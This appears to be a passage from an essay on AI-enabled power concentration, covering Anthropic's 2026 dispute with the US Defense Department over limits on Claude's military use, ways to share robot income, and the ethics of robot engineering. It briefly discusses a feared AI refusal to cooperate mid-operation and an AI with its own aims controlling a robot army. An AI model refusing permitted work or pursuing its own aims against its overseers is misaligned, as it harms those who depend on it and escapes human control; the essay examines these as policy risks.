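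### Can a supplier say no?

Forethought considers contracts between AI companies and governments especially promising, because they are fairly easy to arrange and would address a large part of the risk. It also points out that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested this claim.

The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that officials can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous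 weapons and can't be counted on to show the judgment that trained troops do. But he accepted that such weapons might eventually be critical for national defence.

The department responded by treating Anthropic as a security risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, according to Built In. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes how the department formally barred Anthropic's products from its supply chain on 3 March under two laws.

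Anthropic sued and got opposite results under the two laws. In August a California judge ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of the company. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a supplier that openly enforced its own restrictions.

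Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government has urged the court to refuse.

Forethought was right that the government couldn't rewrite the contract, but the government could punish the supplier and look for another. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling may allow agencies to exclude other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Contract terms are therefore a weak safeguard against a head of state unless most of the good suppliers insist on them.

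The department was also reasonably concerned that if soldiers depend on a system, its maker's refusal during a battle could cost lives. A company that could veto the use of an army's robots would also hold a great deal of power without being elected. Limits set by a legislature would avoid this problem and apply to every supplier. "Any lawful use" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Amodei's example of the purchased records suggests that American law has large gaps.

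### Sharing the income from robots

Controls on weapons would not help people who lose their bargaining power because employers no longer need them. Alt and colleagues worry that a few fleet owners could take most of what robots produce, while people do low-paid work that robots can't yet do. Governments could tax the owners or spread ownership more widely.

A tax on capital could replace the revenue that governments lose when wages fall. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and pays 25% of it in tax. If a robot takes the job and earns its owner a $40,000 profit, a 25% tax on that profit brings in the same $10,000, but the government now depends on the owner for it instead of the worker. A few large owners could threaten to move their investments abroad, although factories are harder to move than money. Capital taxes can therefore pay for schools and pensions, but they don't restore the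 influence workers had when their labor was needed.

Paying the money directly to citizens would help more, especially if the law made the payments hard to cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built with oil revenue since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. The dividend has survived, but people who lived on such a payment would need stronger protection, perhaps in a constitution.

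Personal shares in robot companies would be harder for a government to cut than benefit payments, but their owners could sell them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up owning much of the industry. A rule against selling the shares would prevent this. The shares would also need to carry voting rights, because dividends alone give people no say over what the robots do.

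If households and small firms owned the robots, they could withhold them from a ruler. But this conflicts with RAND's advice to limit robots' abilities, because capable robots in millions of homes would also give hijackers more targets. The conflict is smaller if the robots can work without a connection to the manufacturer, since one corrupted update could not then reach them all.

All these safeguards depend on a government that obeys the law. They would do the most good if countries adopted them while employers and armies still needed people, which means before most people felt much need for the safeguards.

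### Is it ethical to work on general-purpose robots?

Some people concerned about AI safety think it is wrong to work on general-purpose robots at all. Robots could attack a ruler's opponents and replace the soldiers and workers who can now restrain rulers by refusing to cooperate. An engineer who helps robots climb stairs or fit cables contributes to both, whatever the employer intends. Some critics add that the likeliest abusers are today's rich and powerful, who could get the robots without breaking any rules.

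Robots could replace the people who might refuse a dictator's orders, and few other technologies do that. A dictator's lorries, for example, still need drivers, who can refuse to drive. This argument against building such robots also applies to autonomous weapons and a good deal of AI, but a common objection is that it would rule out all dual-use technology, meaning anything with both peaceful and military uses. That objection works only against the simpler claim that people shouldn't build what others could misuse. The simpler claim would rule out lorries and radios, which dictators have used, and small drones, which were toys before they became the main cause of deaths in the war in Ukraine.

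The argument also depends on how likely the worst outcome is. If robots had a 5% chance of causing a lasting dictatorship, building them would be worthwhile on average only if the benefits in the other 95% of cases exceeded one nineteenth of the loss. People who expect such a dictatorship to last for centuries will think no benefit is large enough. But going without robots is also risky, because a democracy with none might face a dictatorship with millions.

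Others say that AI research matters more, because robots lag behind software and an AI system with its own aims and a robot army could be a worse enemy than a human dictator. This is a good reason for campaigners to worry about AI first, but work on robots may still be harmful. The two kinds of work are also becoming hard to separate. Language models now control robots, so a researcher who works only on software may do more to make robots capable than someone who designs their joints. Robots will also matter more if AI stays near human level, because software alone would be less able to take over.

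The lost benefits could be enormous. Alt and colleagues expect capable robots to make houses, food and medicine much cheaper, take over dangerous jobs, and let elderly and disabled people live more independently. But many of these benefits don't require a machine that can do every job. If Drexler is right that specialised machines do most production better, they could provide much of the cheaper housing and food. Home care would be harder to provide this way because the tasks vary so much.

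An engineer who resigns may not change much, because the company will often hire a replacement. For the same reason, an engineer who stays adds less harm and less good than it might seem. It then matters more what the engineer does that a likely replacement wouldn't, such as insisting on secure updates or refusing to help arm the robots. Safety research is an obvious alternative, although Alt and colleagues acknowledge that it can also speed up the technology.

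The case against working on robots is strong for some jobs but too weak to condemn the whole field. Building armed robots that answer to one politician is very hard to defend, and so is giving a manufacturer secret control over machines it has sold. Work on a hospital robot with limited abilities is easy to defend. Making general-purpose robots for ordinary customers falls in between, and whether it is defensible depends largely on who will own the robots and whether anyone can check what they do. Skilled robot engineers are hard to replace for now, so those who stay in the field can demand such checks as a condition of their work.
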